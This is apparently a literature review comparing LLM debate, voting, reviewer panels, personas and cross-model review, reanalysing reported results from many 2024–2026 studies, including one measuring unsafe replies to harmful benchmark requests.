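*Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi, 2026) compares a single answer, a vote over three answers, and a debate between two agents with a moderator. Each method could use at most 960 output tokens per question. MuSiQue is a set of questions that require combining facts from several passages.

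| Test | Model | One answer | Three votes | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | Llama 3.1 8B | 39.7% | 40.3% | 43.7% |
| | Ministral 3 8B | 48.3% | 49.0% | 47.0% |
| GSM8K | Llama 3.1 8B | 81.3% | 83.3% | 60.7% |
| | Ministral 3 8B | 90.7% | 74.7% | 79.3% |

No method is best in every row. A shared token limit doesn't isolate the effect of exchange, because the methods used different amounts of it. In the one row where debate scores highest, the typical debate used 518 tokens and the typical vote used 26. The limit may also have hurt debate on GSM8K, because it had to cover seven calls, with 192 tokens for each opening answer and 64 for each closing statement. Ministral's low score with three votes probably reflects a temperature that was too high for arithmetic.

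Debate helped Llama on MuSiQue when all three votes differed. On those 74 questions, it corrected 16 wrong results and spoiled two right ones. On the 127 questions where all three votes agreed, it corrected 17 and spoiled 18. Three different answers leave a vote with no majority, so a fourth and fifth attempt might also have helped. The vote used so few tokens that the limit left room for several more attempts.

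Hu and colleagues also tested solitary critique on the 127 questions with unanimous votes. They asked Llama to give one reason its answer might be wrong and then choose whether to change it. Llama changed all 127 answers, including 66 that had been right. Asking a model to find a fault can lead it to change its answer whether or not a fault exists, so a critique arm needs a version of the prompt that doesn't presume one.

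### Debate ahead of voting

Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency*, found an advantage for debate. They tested Llama 3.1 70B on 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and estimated each method's processing time. A single answer scored 64.3%, the best voting setup 68.7%, the best debate setup 70.0%, and a method called mixture-of-agents 71.4%. Self-refinement scored lower than a single answer despite using more computation.

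In mixture-of-agents, several agents answer independently, and each agent in the next layer reads all those answers and writes a combined one. After a few layers, a final agent writes the result. Here all the agents were copies of one model with the same instructions, so the lead doesn't come from different models or assigned perspectives. It may come from merging the answers instead of counting them, because an agent can combine correct steps from several attempts into a final answer that none of them reached, which a vote can't do.

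The advantage over voting is less certain than it looks. Each score is the best of several configurations on the same questions, and debate and mixture-of-agents had more settings to vary than voting did. The best configurations also used different numbers of answers (ten for voting, eight for debate and 16 for the mixture), though all stayed within about 20 times the computation of a single answer. With 1,000 questions, each score has a standard error of about 1.5 points, although a comparison on the same questions is somewhat more precise than that. Debate's 1.3-point lead could therefore easily be due to chance and selection.

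Ferreira and colleagues also used MMLU-Pro, with 100 questions and their 23 models. Nine votes beat debate there, 62.8% to 60.8%, so the choice of test doesn't explain the disagreement. They fixed their debates at three agents and three rounds, whereas Wunderlich and colleagues searched for the best combination, which was four agents and two rounds. In the Wunderlich experiments, adding agents usually helped, at least up to four, but adding rounds made two-agent debates worse and had no clear effect on larger ones. Testing the four-agent, two-round debate on new questions, without searching again, would show whether it keeps its lead.

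### Unsafe replies

Voting requires answers that a program can match. For free text, Ferreira and colleagues had to change the measure, so they pooled the claims from nine independent biographies. Of the checkable claims, 64.6% were correct, compared with 55.6% for debate. But this control doesn't produce a single biography that a user could read. The safety of replies is a similar case, and it is where debate has its strongest result against solitary revision.

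*RedDebate* (Asad, Obadinma and colleagues, 2025) had three different models respond to harmful requests from the HarmBench test set. Another model, LlamaGuard, judged whether each reply was safe. The table gives the percentage of unsafe replies over three rounds for two groups of models.

| Arm | Mistral, Llama, Phi | Gemma, Qwen, R1 |
|---|---|---|
| One reply | 38.7 | 44.4 |
| Solitary revision | 32.9 | 37.0 |
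| Debate among peers | 28.8 | 34.7 |
| Debate with a devil and an angel | 24.9 | 36.4 |
| Debate with a questioner | 21.0 | 28.9 |

In the first group, solitary revision added 5.8 points, reading peers' answers added another 4.1, and a questioner who asked for evidence and pointed out gaps added 7.8 more. In the second group, the corresponding gains were 7.4, 2.3 and 5.8 points. On this task, unlike on the exam questions, reading peers' answers helped both groups beyond the effect of extra passes.

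That benefit was uneven. In the first group, Mistral's share of unsafe replies fell from 48.5% with solitary revision to 37.2% with peers, while Llama's, the lowest of the three, rose from 19.1% to 21.3%. In the second group, the two less safe models improved by three to four points and the safest stayed the same. The less safe models probably learned from the safer ones, which isn't possible among ten copies of one model. The questioner was also a different model, GPT-4o-mini, so its effect combines that of a new role with that of a new model, although a weaker model in the same role still helped. The devil role, which attacks every reply, and the angel role, which supports it, improved on plain debate in one group but not in the other.

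Asad and colleagues then compared debate with self-critique guided by written safety rules. Self-critique still produced more unsafe replies when given enough extra revisions to use about as many tokens as debate. However, in the closely related round-by-round comparison, the debaters also had a memory of lessons from earlier failures. Without memory, debate with a questioner produced unsafe replies on HarmBench more often than self-critique with the same number of revisions (21.0% against 15.4% in the first group and 28.9% against 8.3% in the second). With lessons stored as text, debate's rates fell slightly below those of self-critique, to 15.2% and 6.4%. LlamaGuard both decided which failures led to lessons and scored the results, so the memory gave debaters information about the scoring that self-critique lacked. On CoSafe, a set of unsafe requests spread over a conversation, debate produced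 fewer unsafe replies than self-critique even without memory (4.5% against 8.1% and 5.8% against 11.2%).

They also sampled five independent replies from each model in the second group. An average of 42.7% were unsafe, compared with 28.9% in the debate with a questioner. Taking more samples doesn't make the average reply safer, so this comparison leaves out the benefit of choosing the best reply. If a perfect selector picked a safe reply whenever one of the five was safe, 29.7% of requests would end with an unsafe reply, close to the debate's 28.9%.

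The measure also makes revision look better than it does on exam questions. A model that becomes more cautious in every round will give fewer unsafe replies, even if it refuses too often. Revising exam answers can replace correct ones with wrong ones. Asad and colleagues checked for excessive refusal in debaters with memory and found few refusals of harmless questions.

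## Reviewer panels: personas, number of reviewers and number of rounds

In a review panel, one model writes the draft and others comment on it, whereas in a debate each model both answers the question and criticises the others. An experimenter can therefore keep the number of passes fixed and change only the reviewers, for example by giving them different personas.

### Strict and lenient reviewers

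In MARS, Wang and colleagues' peer-review system, a meta-reviewer merges the independent reviews, and the author revises at most once in the main experiments. They tested it with plain reviewers, who all had the same instructions, and with reviewers who had personas. The passes and the merging step stayed the same, so the plain panel is a suitable control for the personas. The table gives accuracy in percent, as plain reviewers / reviewers with personas.

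| Model | GPQA | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 36.3 / 34.0 | 71.0 / 72.0 | 75.7 / 73.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48.3 / 47.0 | 85.7 / 85.7 | 98.0 / 97.0 |
| Mixtral 8x7b | 37.3 / 35.7 | 63.0 / 66.7 | 69.0 / 66.0 |
| Mixtral 8x22b | 44.0 / 40.0 | 77.7 / 80.0 | 90.3 / 88.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 60.0 / 56.7 | 84.7 / 82.7 | 97.7 / 97.0 |
| Average | 45.2 / 42.7 | 76.4 / 77.4 | 86.1 / 84.4 |

All five models did worse with personas on both GPQA and GSM8K. On MMLU, three improved, one stayed the same and one lost two points. Wang and colleagues call the overall MMLU result a marginal improvement. Each score comes from three runs of 100 problems, so a gap of two or three points for one model could easily be chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for the ten losses on GPQA and GSM8K. If personas had no effect and the comparisons were independent, all ten would point the same way only about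 once in 500 times.

In interview coding, extra passes with two of the three perspectives did better than an extra pass without one. The personas in MARS, by contrast, differed only in strictness. The conservative reviewer may reject an answer only after two independent checks. The aggressive reviewer rejects an answer if any essential step is missing or unjustified, and must list at least two weaknesses even when the answer is correct. Because these instructions change how readily a reviewer rejects an answer more than what it looks for, the MARS result is weak evidence about panels whose members have different expertise, such as a physicist and a chemist reviewing GPQA answers.

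The plain reviewers' prompt also tells them to work through the question, choose an option and approve the author's answer if it matches. Each review is therefore another attempt at the question, and the panel works partly like a vote. On GPQA, a vote over independent answers averaged 41.7%, 3.5 points below the plain panel and only 1.0 point below the panel with personas. The plain panel used about twice as many tokens, so its lead over the vote may come from the additional attempts.

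### Two explanations for the missing gain

Wang and colleagues offer two explanations based on reading the reviews, but give no counts for either. One is that identical reviewers' comments already differ by chance, so personas add little. The other is over-correction, in which aggressive reviewers criticise correct answers, which confuses the meta-reviewer and leads the author to replace a right answer with a wrong one.

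Chance variation in reviewers' comments can explain why personas didn't help, but not why accuracy fell. Researchers could test this explanation by measuring whether the comments of a conservative and an aggressive reviewer overlap less than those of two plain reviewers. They could also run both panels at a temperature near zero. If personas are redundant because sampling already varies the comments, they should start to help once that variation is gone.

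Over-correction would explain a loss, and the aggressive prompt encourages it by requiring the reviewer to find weaknesses in every answer. In an extreme case, Llama changed all 127 of its answers when Hu and colleagues asked it for a reason each might be wrong. But over-correction lowers accuracy by changing right answers to wrong ones, so the loss should be largest where most first answers are right. A single answer was right 39% of the time on GPQA, 74% on MMLU and 83% on GSM8K, yet the loss was largest on GPQA, and there was a small gain on MMLU. This doesn't rule out over-correction, because an author may give in to criticism more easily on hard questions.

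A direct test would count how many correct answers each panel makes wrong and how many wrong answers it corrects. It would also include an all-conservative panel and an all-aggressive panel. If over-correction is the cause, the aggressive panel should make more correct answers wrong than any other panel, and the conservative panel should make no more wrong than the plain one.

### Do personas widen the range of comments?

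Yao (2026), in *More Is Not More*, tested whether personas make a model's output more varied than repetition alone does. Seven models answered 100 open-ended questions from real chat logs, such as why some men are uncomfortable with assertive women. Each model answered each question 20 times at each of five levels of detail:

- none: a standard prompt with no identity
- occupation: one sentence, such as "You are an elementary school teacher"
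- basic: also a name, age, race, gender and location
- mid: also education, income, family, religion and politics
- biography: also about 150 words of life story

The arm without personas has as many answers as the others, so it controls for chance variation. Another model extracted the opinions from the answers, and Yao turned each opinion into an embedding. The distance between two opinions is 1 minus the cosine similarity of their embeddings. The table gives the average distance over all pairs, averaged over the seven models.

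| Persona detail | Average distance |
|---|---|
| None | 0.599 |
| Occupation | 0.659 |
| Basic | 0.652 |
| Mid | 0.655 |
| Biography | 0.672 |

A single sentence about an occupation gives about 80% of the total gain, and adding a name and demographic details slightly reduces the gain on average. Llama 4 Maverick is the main exception, since roughly half its gain comes after the first step. Raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.0 added at most 0.004, and an instruction to consider diverse perspectives added at most 0.015.

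Chance variation therefore can't always replace personas. This is consistent with the result from MARS because the tasks are so different. An opinion question has many defensible answers, whereas reviewers of an exam answer should all reach the same verdict.

Yao also concludes that adding people to the pool matters more than describing each one in detail. When Yao split the 20 biographies into four random groups of five, 59% to 82% of one group's opinion categories, depending on the model, had no close match in another group. This suggests each new group adds many new opinions. But adding people also adds answers, and two small sets of opinions will often fail to match by chance.

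Yao's 29% baseline for chance comes from splitting 20 answers without personas into two halves. Each half contained about three times as many opinions as a group of five people, so close matches were easier to find. Groups of five repeated answers without personas would give a fairer baseline. Expanding the pool from five people to 20 barely changed the average distance between opinions. Choosing more people over longer descriptions still seems sensible, since the descriptions add so little, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

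The human evaluation in the same study didn't include answers without a persona, so the evidence for the largest step comes only from embeddings. When judges compared individual answers from occupation and biography personas, they found the biography answer broader in 27% of judgments and the occupation answer broader in 44%. This is the reverse of the embedding result, but the difference was not statistically significant. Personal detail may register as a new opinion in the embeddings. For instance, a model with a teacher persona pointed out that girls who speak up in class get called bossy, which may be a familiar opinion placed in a school setting.

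### Different comments and useful comments

Variety helps a panel only if some of the additional comments improve the text. Suppose three identical reviewers make 10 different comments, six of them correct, while three reviewers with personas make 15, seven of them correct. The panel with personas is more varied and finds one more fault, but the author now has to recognise eight bad comments instead of four. An irrelevant comment can also raise a diversity score, because it is unlike all the others. Yao acknowledges that the measures could reward off-topic opinions in this way.

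An earlier system shows that personas can help by making comments more relevant. *Collective Critics for Creative Story Generation* (Bae and Kim, 2024) uses three critics to improve story plans. Each critic has a different criterion: an original theme and setting, an unusual structure, or an unusual ending. A model also invents an expert persona for each critic to suit the story, such as a social worker for a story about a journalist in the inner city. A leader chooses one of the three suggestions for the revision, and after three rounds an evaluator chooses the best version.

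The persona ablation removed the expert personas but kept the three criteria, so the critics still had different instructions. Without a persona, one critic suggested a parallel universe for a story about a new energy source. Human judges compared ten plans from each arm and could rate both plans in a pair as good. With personas, the share rated good rose from 70% to 95% for coherence, but only from 80% to 85% for interest and from 60% to 65% for creativity. Five points is equivalent to half a plan out of ten, so only the gain in coherence is noticeable. GPT-4 also compared 100 pairs and favoured the plans made with personas on all measures.

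The personas themselves may not have caused the improvement. The call that creates the experts takes the story plan as input and lists what each expert should examine, so the critics also receive instructions specific to the story. Lin and colleagues' interview prompts had a similar problem because they added evaluation criteria along with the perspectives.

Bae and Kim also compared three critics who shared one criterion with three critics who had different ones. The interview study lacked this comparison of identical and varied reviewers. However, Bae and Kim report only examples, not scores, for the two groups. Revision changed the plan's themes when the critics shared one criterion, and also added flashbacks when they had three. These examples show that varied criteria can change more parts of a plan, but not that the plan improves.

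How a panel merges its comments may also affect whether variety helps. A leader that chooses one suggestion can ignore the bad ones, so a more varied panel gives it a better chance of finding a good one. In MARS, the meta-reviewer combines the reviews into one verdict, so a wrong objection can influence the result. Running each panel with the other's merging step would test this.

### Hiding the other writers' revisions

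Feedback can also make texts more alike. In *LLM Review*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent this by limiting what writers see. Three writers with fixed personas, such as a humanistic, a futuristic and an ecological writer, each write a science fiction story of about 300 words from the same prompt. They comment on one another's drafts and then revise their own. Each writer sees the others' first drafts and their comments on its own draft, but never their revised stories.

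Li and colleagues call this blind peer review, although it hides revisions instead of names. They reason that a comment can point out a weakness without supplying replacement text, while reading someone else's improved story encourages a writer to borrow its themes and phrases.

The study compared blind review with one writer working alone and with three other group methods, using the small model Llama-3.2-3B. The rating is the average of GPT-4o's 0-to-5 scores on five criteria, including logic, characters and world-building. The distance is 1 minus a story's similarity to the closest passage in a collection of about 1,000 classic science fiction novels.

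| Arm | How it works | Rating | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single writer | One attempt, no feedback | 3.54 | 0.345 |
| Teacher | One teacher advises all the writers | 3.64 | 0.393 |
| Debate | Writers challenge one another's drafts, without personas | 3.74 | 0.424 |
| Discussion | Writers read one another's changing drafts | 3.84 | 0.435 |
| Blind review | Writers exchange comments but hide revisions | 4.00 | 0.441 |

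Blind review scores highest on both distance and rating, but hiding revisions is probably not the main reason. Writers in the discussion arm read one another's changing drafts and still achieved nearly all of blind review's gain in distance and about two thirds of its gain in rating. Discussion also lacks explicit critique, which could explain some of the remaining difference.

The distance measure can't detect convergence between the writers either, because it compares each story with old novels rather than with the other two stories. A better test would repeat blind review with the revised drafts visible and measure the distance between the three final stories.

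Yao's experiment gives more direct evidence that reading others' answers narrows the output. When answers were independent, biographies increased the number of distinct categories of opinion by 46%, after adjustment for the number of opinions. In a group discussion, the increase was only 15%. The discussion had five people and the independent arm had 20, so part of the difference may come from group size.

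Li and colleagues don't include a writer who revises alone for three rounds, so blind review's lead over a single attempt combines the effects of extra passes, personas and other reviewers' comments. Blind review also takes about nine times as much computation as a single attempt with the same model. They report that a one-billion-parameter model with blind review scored higher than a three-billion-parameter model writing once, 3.73 to 3.54, but the smaller model used roughly three times as much computation.

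The single writer's average may also be low because some stories failed completely. Its scores for the use of scientific concepts average 3.62, with a standard deviation of 1.14, compared with 3.98 and 0.24 for blind review. If 9% of the single writer's stories had scored zero and the rest 3.98, the average and standard deviation would match those reported. Much of blind review's benefit could then come from repairing failed stories. With Qwen2.5-3B, the single writer's scores vary less and blind review still leads by 0.6 points, so failed stories can't explain all of its advantage.

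The human ratings don't resolve this, because the nine students rated only the stories from blind review and none from the other arms. Their average ratings on the five criteria were between 3.94 and 4.02. Their scores correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.61 to 0.69, which is reasonable support for using GPT-4o to rate these stories.

### More reviewers or more rounds

Li and colleagues varied the number of rounds and the number of writers in separate experiments. When they kept the number of writers at three, most ratings peaked at three rounds, but those for scientific concepts and logic rose slightly until the fourth round and then fell. When they kept the number of rounds at three, three writers produced the best stories, and all five ratings fell as more writers joined.

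Neither experiment holds the total number of calls fixed. Three writers take 9 turns in three rounds and 12 in four, while six writers take 18 turns in three rounds. Adding writers increases the number of critiques even faster. If everyone reviews everyone else, three writers produce 6 critiques per round and six writers produce 30.

The additional calls may therefore be the cause of any rise in ratings. This objection doesn't apply where ratings fall, because a larger budget produced worse stories. Researchers could test whether a fixed budget should go to more writers or more rounds by comparing six writers over two rounds with three writers over four, since both take twelve turns. They would also need to match tokens, because the larger group exchanges more critiques.

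Li and colleagues suggest that additional writers dilute the feedback. In a group of six, each writer receives five critiques per round, compared with two in a group of three, and five may be too many for such a small model to use well. Each additional writer also has a new persona, which may be worse than the first three. If results still declined in larger groups when each writer received only two critiques, the cause would have to be something other than the number of critiques.

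In MARS, by contrast, accuracy on GPQA generally rose as Wang and colleagues added agents, and token use grew in proportion to the number of reviewers. The meta-reviewer may help because it gives the author agent a single summary, however many reviews there are. More reviewers also mean more attempts at the question, so a vote with the same budget might have improved too. A new reviewer adds less if it often makes the same mistakes as the existing ones.

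More rounds can also improve one quality while making another worse. In Bae and Kim's GPT-4 comparisons of story plans from successive rounds, creativity rose and coherence fell. The best number of rounds therefore depends on which quality matters more, so their system keeps every version and chooses among them at the end.

One revision pass may help more than several new drafts on tasks where that pass fixes most of what revision can fix. *RubricRefine* (2026) tested this on tool-use tasks, with a rubric to check each attempt. The first round of refinement raised the success rate by 17 percentage points, and later rounds added almost nothing. Drawing more candidates and selecting one with a rubric improved results more gradually, and selecting from five candidates still did worse than one round of refinement.

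*More Rounds, More Noise* (2026), Song's follow-up on planted errors, recommends reviewing once in a fresh session and using any remaining compute for independent parallel reviews. Song's results with pooled reviews suggest that parallel reviews help only if they are combined well.

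## A different model as the reviewer

Giving the same model a reviewer persona changes only its instructions, whereas a different model has had different training. Review by a different model should give a better result because the second model may not share the first one's errors and has no draft of its own to favour. But the second model may also be stronger, which would confound any comparison between self-review and review by another model.

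### One review in each direction

Xiang and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as both writer and reviewer. Each model wrote programs for 116 medium and hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent programming-contest problems with hidden tests, then reviewed its own drafts and the other's. The reviewer received the problem and the draft, looked for faults and returned a final program, which could be the draft unchanged. It could not run the program and had no memory of earlier attempts.

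Allowing only one pass and no tests isolates the effect of the reviewer's identity, because two reviewers of the same writer start from the same draft and prompt. In a loop, each reviewer's second review would examine a program that its first had changed, so the two reviewers would soon be working on different programs and might stop after different numbers of passes. Test results would give both reviewers outside evidence, which could hide a difference in how well they find errors by reading.

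| Writer | Reviewer | Problems solved | Percentage (95% interval) | Drafts repaired | Drafts broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | None | 83 | 71.6 (62.9–79.3) | | |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 98 | 84.5 (77.6–90.5) | 21 | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | Claude | 104 | 89.7 (83.6–94.8) | 26 | 5 |
| Claude | None | 106 | 91.4 (86.2–95.7) | | |
| Claude | Claude | 106 | 91.4 (86.2–95.7) | 3 | 3 |
| Claude | GPT-5.5 | 96 | 82.8 (75.9–89.7) | 3 | 13 |

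Claude's review raised the score of GPT-5.5's drafts by 18.1 points, compared with 12.9 points for a matched pass in which GPT-5.5 reviewed its own drafts. The change of reviewer therefore accounts for 5.2 points, and more than two thirds of the gain came from having a second pass.

Xiang and colleagues don't report a significance test for the remaining 5.2 points, which amount to six problems. By the McNemar test, a six-problem lead is significant at the 5% level only if Claude's review did better on every problem where the two reviews led to different results (p = 0.03). If it did better on seven and worse on one, p rises to 0.07. Claude's review is unlikely to have done better on all of them, because all five drafts that Claude broke would have to be among the six that GPT-5.5 broke. The evidence that Claude is the better reviewer of these drafts is therefore weak.

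The result is clearer for Claude's drafts. Claude's self-review did better than GPT-5.5's review on 12 of the 14 problems where the two disagreed, a significant difference (p = 0.03 after correction for multiple tests). GPT-5.5's review also did significantly worse than no review (p = 0.046 after correction).

### A different reviewer or a stronger one

On GPT-5.5's drafts, review by Claude beats self-review by 5.2 points. This result alone can't show whether Claude helps because it brings a different perspective or because it is the better programmer of the two on these problems. The opposite pairing helps to separate these explanations. If any different model brings a useful perspective, GPT-5.5 should also beat Claude at reviewing Claude's drafts. It does 8.6 points worse, which suggests that the reviewer's strength matters more.

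A simple model puts numbers on this. Let d be the effect of using a different model from the writer, and s the effect of using Claude instead of GPT-5.5 as the reviewer:

- on GPT-5.5's drafts: d + s = 5.2
- on Claude's drafts: d − s = −8.6

This gives s = 6.9 and d = −1.7. The stronger reviewer adds about seven points, and using a different model as the reviewer adds nothing after accounting for strength. Each estimate has a standard error of a little over two points, assuming the two reviewers disagreed about as often on GPT-5.5's drafts as on Claude's. A different reviewer could still add a small benefit, but it would have to be much smaller than the effect of strength.

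The calculation assumes that both effects are the same for both writers, which is doubtful. GPT-5.5 wrote 33 incorrect programs and Claude only ten, so a reviewer of Claude's drafts could break far more programs than it could repair. Each reviewer repaired three of those ten, so their whole difference on Claude's drafts comes from correct programs that GPT-5.5 broke.

Each model also broke the other's correct programs about twice as often as its own. GPT-5.5 broke 12% of Claude's and 7% of its own, and Claude broke 6% of GPT-5.5's and 3% of its own. Reviewers may be quicker to rewrite unfamiliar code, though the counts are small. In one case, GPT-5.5 replaced a working solution that used a sorted list with one that used another data structure and failed. Xiang and colleagues suggest that Claude makes smaller repairs and GPT-5.5 rewrites more, but they didn't measure this, and their own table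 credits GPT-5.5 with the repair they cite as typical of Claude. Their prompt also requires every reviewer to return a complete program. A prompt that first asks whether the draft needs any change might prevent some of the damage.

Some of the gains on GPT-5.5's drafts may have little to do with review. One repair only removed formatting marks that had stopped the scoring program from reading the solution. GPT-5.5 also took 38.5 seconds on its drafts, compared with 86.2 for Claude, and only 67.9 seconds even with self-review. A second, independent attempt might also have raised its score, but the experiment didn't test this.

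Claude also did no better as a reviewer than as a writer. Its reviews of GPT-5.5's drafts led to 104 correct programs at $0.44 per problem, while Claude alone produced 106 at $0.23. A user with access to both models would have done better to give the whole task to the stronger one. When Tao and colleagues had models revise answers with a partner, the answers likewise improved only when the partner was the stronger model.

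### The critic or the wording

In the code study, the reviewer wrote the final program itself. When the reviewer only writes a critique, the choice of model also changes the critique's length, tone and amount of detail. *Feedback as an Interface* (Liu, Tomori and colleagues, 2026) examined these factors separately in translation. Seven open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters translated sentences from the British and German parliaments in six directions. Every model then scored every translation, including its own, and the original translator revised once after seeing the score and any comments.

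Translation quality was scored from 0 to 100 by xCOMET, a trained model that compares a translation with its source. The original translations scored 83.46, and revisions after self-critique scored 81.40. The published average over all seven critics is 82.13, which implies 82.25 for the six other models. Revisions therefore scored 0.85 points higher on average when a different model was the critic, but both kinds of critique lowered quality. The best other critic for each translator and direction averaged 83.32, but this overstates the benefit of a different critic because the researchers chose those critics after seeing the scores.

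The average advantage also depends heavily on the translator. Mistral-7B, the weakest, scored 3.9 points higher with other models' critiques than with its own. The three best translators scored the same or slightly worse with other models' critiques. A weak translator is probably a weak critic too, so almost any other model's critiques are better than its own. Similarly, in the code study, the benefit of a different reviewer depended on the reviewer being stronger.

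To vary the wording, Liu and colleagues had another model rewrite 29,400 of the critiques and told it to keep the score, the main issue and the recommendation. In one case, a translation said that heart disease kills more people "than any other single factor", but the German said more than all others combined. The short version of the critique named this mistake and one other, and recommended correcting both. The long version quoted the German, explained each problem and listed what the translation got right.

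| Version of the critique | xCOMET after revision |
|---|---|
| Less detail | 83.30 |
| More detail | 80.67 |
| Neutral tone | 83.50 |
| Positive tone | 81.78 |
| Negative tone | 81.69 |

Less detail scored higher than more detail for every translator in every translation direction, by 2.63 points on average (95% interval 2.26 to 3.05). That is about three times the average advantage of using a different critic. The 1.8-point gap between neutral and negative tone is also larger than that advantage.

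These figures show that a change of wording can produce a difference as large as the one between critics, but they don't show what share of the critic's effect is due to wording. To measure that share, Liu and colleagues would have to compare self-critique with other models' critiques after rewriting both in the same style. They have the data to do so, because the rewritten critiques cover all 49 pairs of translator and critic. The original critiques are likely to differ in wording because the evaluation prompt asks only for a score. Comments were optional, so some translators may have received only a number and others a paragraph.

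Two further tests support the effect of detail. Short critiques also led by 0.54 points on a second trained quality measure, which has its own scale. When critics wrote short or long critiques directly, with no rewriting, the short ones led by 1.15 points, although the critics may have made different judgments under the two prompts. The evidence on tone is weaker because some of the rewrites with a negative tone changed the criticism as well as its tone. In a check of 84 rewrites, 70 strictly preserved the original critique, but only seven of the 12 with a negative tone did. Even rewrites that the model was told to keep almost unchanged led to scores 1.87 points lower than the original critiques did, so comparisons between two rewritten versions are more reliable than comparisons with the originals.

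In a separate test on 2,700 translations, a second pass with no feedback raised the score by 0.39 points (95% interval 0.05 to 0.70). Critiques from another model lowered it by 1.2 points on average. With translators of this size, using a different model as the critic mostly reduced the harm done by critique, and users would have done as well by keeping the first translation or asking for a second pass without feedback.

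### A second copy or a second model

Two reviewers can differ from one because there are two of them or because they are different models. Wan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *MAMM-Refine*, varied these two things separately. Their task was to remove statements from a summary that the source document doesn't support. They compared one model, two copies of it, and a pair made up of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at three steps:

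- detecting: decide whether the document supports each sentence, scored by the average of the accuracy on supported and on unsupported sentences
- criticising: explain the error, scored by how often the explanation matches a human annotator's
- correcting: rewrite the summary, scored by MiniCheck, a trained model that checks each sentence against the document

In the two-agent arms, the agents saw each other's responses and could change their answers. When criticising and correcting, they chose among finished candidates instead of writing new ones together. MediaSum is a set of interview transcripts, and MeetingBank is a set of meeting transcripts.

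| Step | GPT-4o | Claude | Two GPT-4o | Two Claude | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting, MediaSum | 72.1 | 72.7 | 72.5 | 72.5 | 74.3 |
| Detecting, MeetingBank | 76.5 | 77.7 | 75.5 | 76.1 | 80.2 |
| Criticising | 67.1 | 68.3 | 69.5 | 68.3 | 68.9 |
| Correcting | 84.6 | 82.8 | 84.9 | 82.5 | 83.4 |

The fairest baseline for the mixed pair is the average of the two pairs of copies, because it contains the same two models in equal parts. This largely removes the difference in strength that complicates the code study. In percentage points, the changes are:

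| Step | Adding a second copy | Replacing one copy with the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting, MediaSum | +0.1 | +1.8 |
| Detecting, MeetingBank | −1.3 | +4.4 |
| Criticising | +1.2 | 0.0 |
| Correcting | 0.0 | −0.3 |

A different model helped only with detecting errors. This makes sense if the two models overlook different errors but can both explain and repair an error once they know where it is. When the critics received the human annotators' labels, even single models identified the right error 95 to 99% of the time. The result also agrees with Song's finding that reviews by two different models overlap less than two reviews by the same model.

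The gain on MediaSum is small for a test of 324 sentences, and part of it may come from extra passes. Each debate ended when the agents agreed, or after ten rounds at most, and copies of one model probably agree sooner than a mixed pair. Running every debate for the same number of rounds would remove this difference.

In the full system, which uses the best choice for each step, a mixed pair detects errors, two copies of Claude criticise and two copies of GPT-4o correct. The table gives MiniCheck scores for the final summaries, including those from UltraChat, a third set of documents.

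| Detecting | Criticising | Correcting | MediaSum | MeetingBank | UltraChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 79.2 | 86.6 | 80.5 |
| Claude | Claude | GPT-4o | 78.7 | 86.1 | 81.3 |
| Two GPT-4o | Two GPT-4o | Two GPT-4o | 79.9 | 87.0 | 79.9 |
| None | Two Claude | Two GPT-4o | 81.7 | 86.7 | 80.8 |
| One of each | Two Claude | Two GPT-4o | 82.4 | 87.4 | 81.5 |

The first two rows are the closest comparison of self-review with review by another model. Replacing GPT-4o with Claude as the reviewer changed the scores by −0.5, −0.5 and +0.8 points, so it made no consistent difference. In the last two rows, adding the mixed detector raised the score by 0.7 points on each set. The full system scored highest throughout, but its MiniCheck lead over the other complete pipelines was not statistically significant. *MAMM-Refine* has no pipeline in which GPT-4o reviews summaries and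 Claude corrects them, so its pipeline results can't separate the effect of using a different model as the reviewer from the effect of using a stronger one.

### How many errors two models share

A reviewer that would have made the same mistake as the writer is likely to approve it. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same wrong option when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. On four-option questions, pairs drawn from 71 models agreed 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen at random among the wrong options. On a harder set, mostly with ten options, pairs drawn from 349 models agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

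Suppose a reviewer would also fail on 50 of the 100 questions that a writer got wrong. At 60% agreement, it would give the writer's wrong answer on 30 of those 50 and a different wrong answer on the other 20. If agreement fell to the chance level of a third, it would give the same wrong answer on only about 17. It would then object to about 13 more of the writer's errors, but its own answers to those questions would still be wrong. Lower correlation helps a reviewer detect errors, but correcting them also depends on its ability. This fits the results of Wan and colleagues, whose mixed pair was better at detecting errors but not at correcting them.

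Choosing a reviewer from another company only slightly reduces how often the two models make the same mistake. When both models got a four-option question wrong, two from the same company chose the same wrong answer 2.2 percentage points more often than other pairs of similar accuracy. Accuracy mattered much more. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13.5 points more often than two average ones. A user who pairs the two best models may therefore get less variety than they would expect from different companies' models. Some of the shared answers marked wrong may be correct, because accurate models will also agree when the answer key is wrong.

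Kim and colleagues also used each company's best model to grade the others, with its answers as the answer key. These graders overrated weaker models by accepting wrong answers that matched their own. They underrated stronger models because they marked right answers wrong whenever their own answers differed. GPT-5.5 may have broken Claude's working programs for a similar reason.

For a whole panel, shared errors limit how much each additional model can contribute. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another. With k judges whose errors have an average correlation of φ, the number of effectively independent votes is

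n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

The average correlation was 0.39, so nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent ones. Even an unlimited number of judges with this correlation would be equivalent to only 2.6. The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of items and its best member on 71.8%. On a second set of sentences, the best member was right on 84.2% and the panel on 77.7%.

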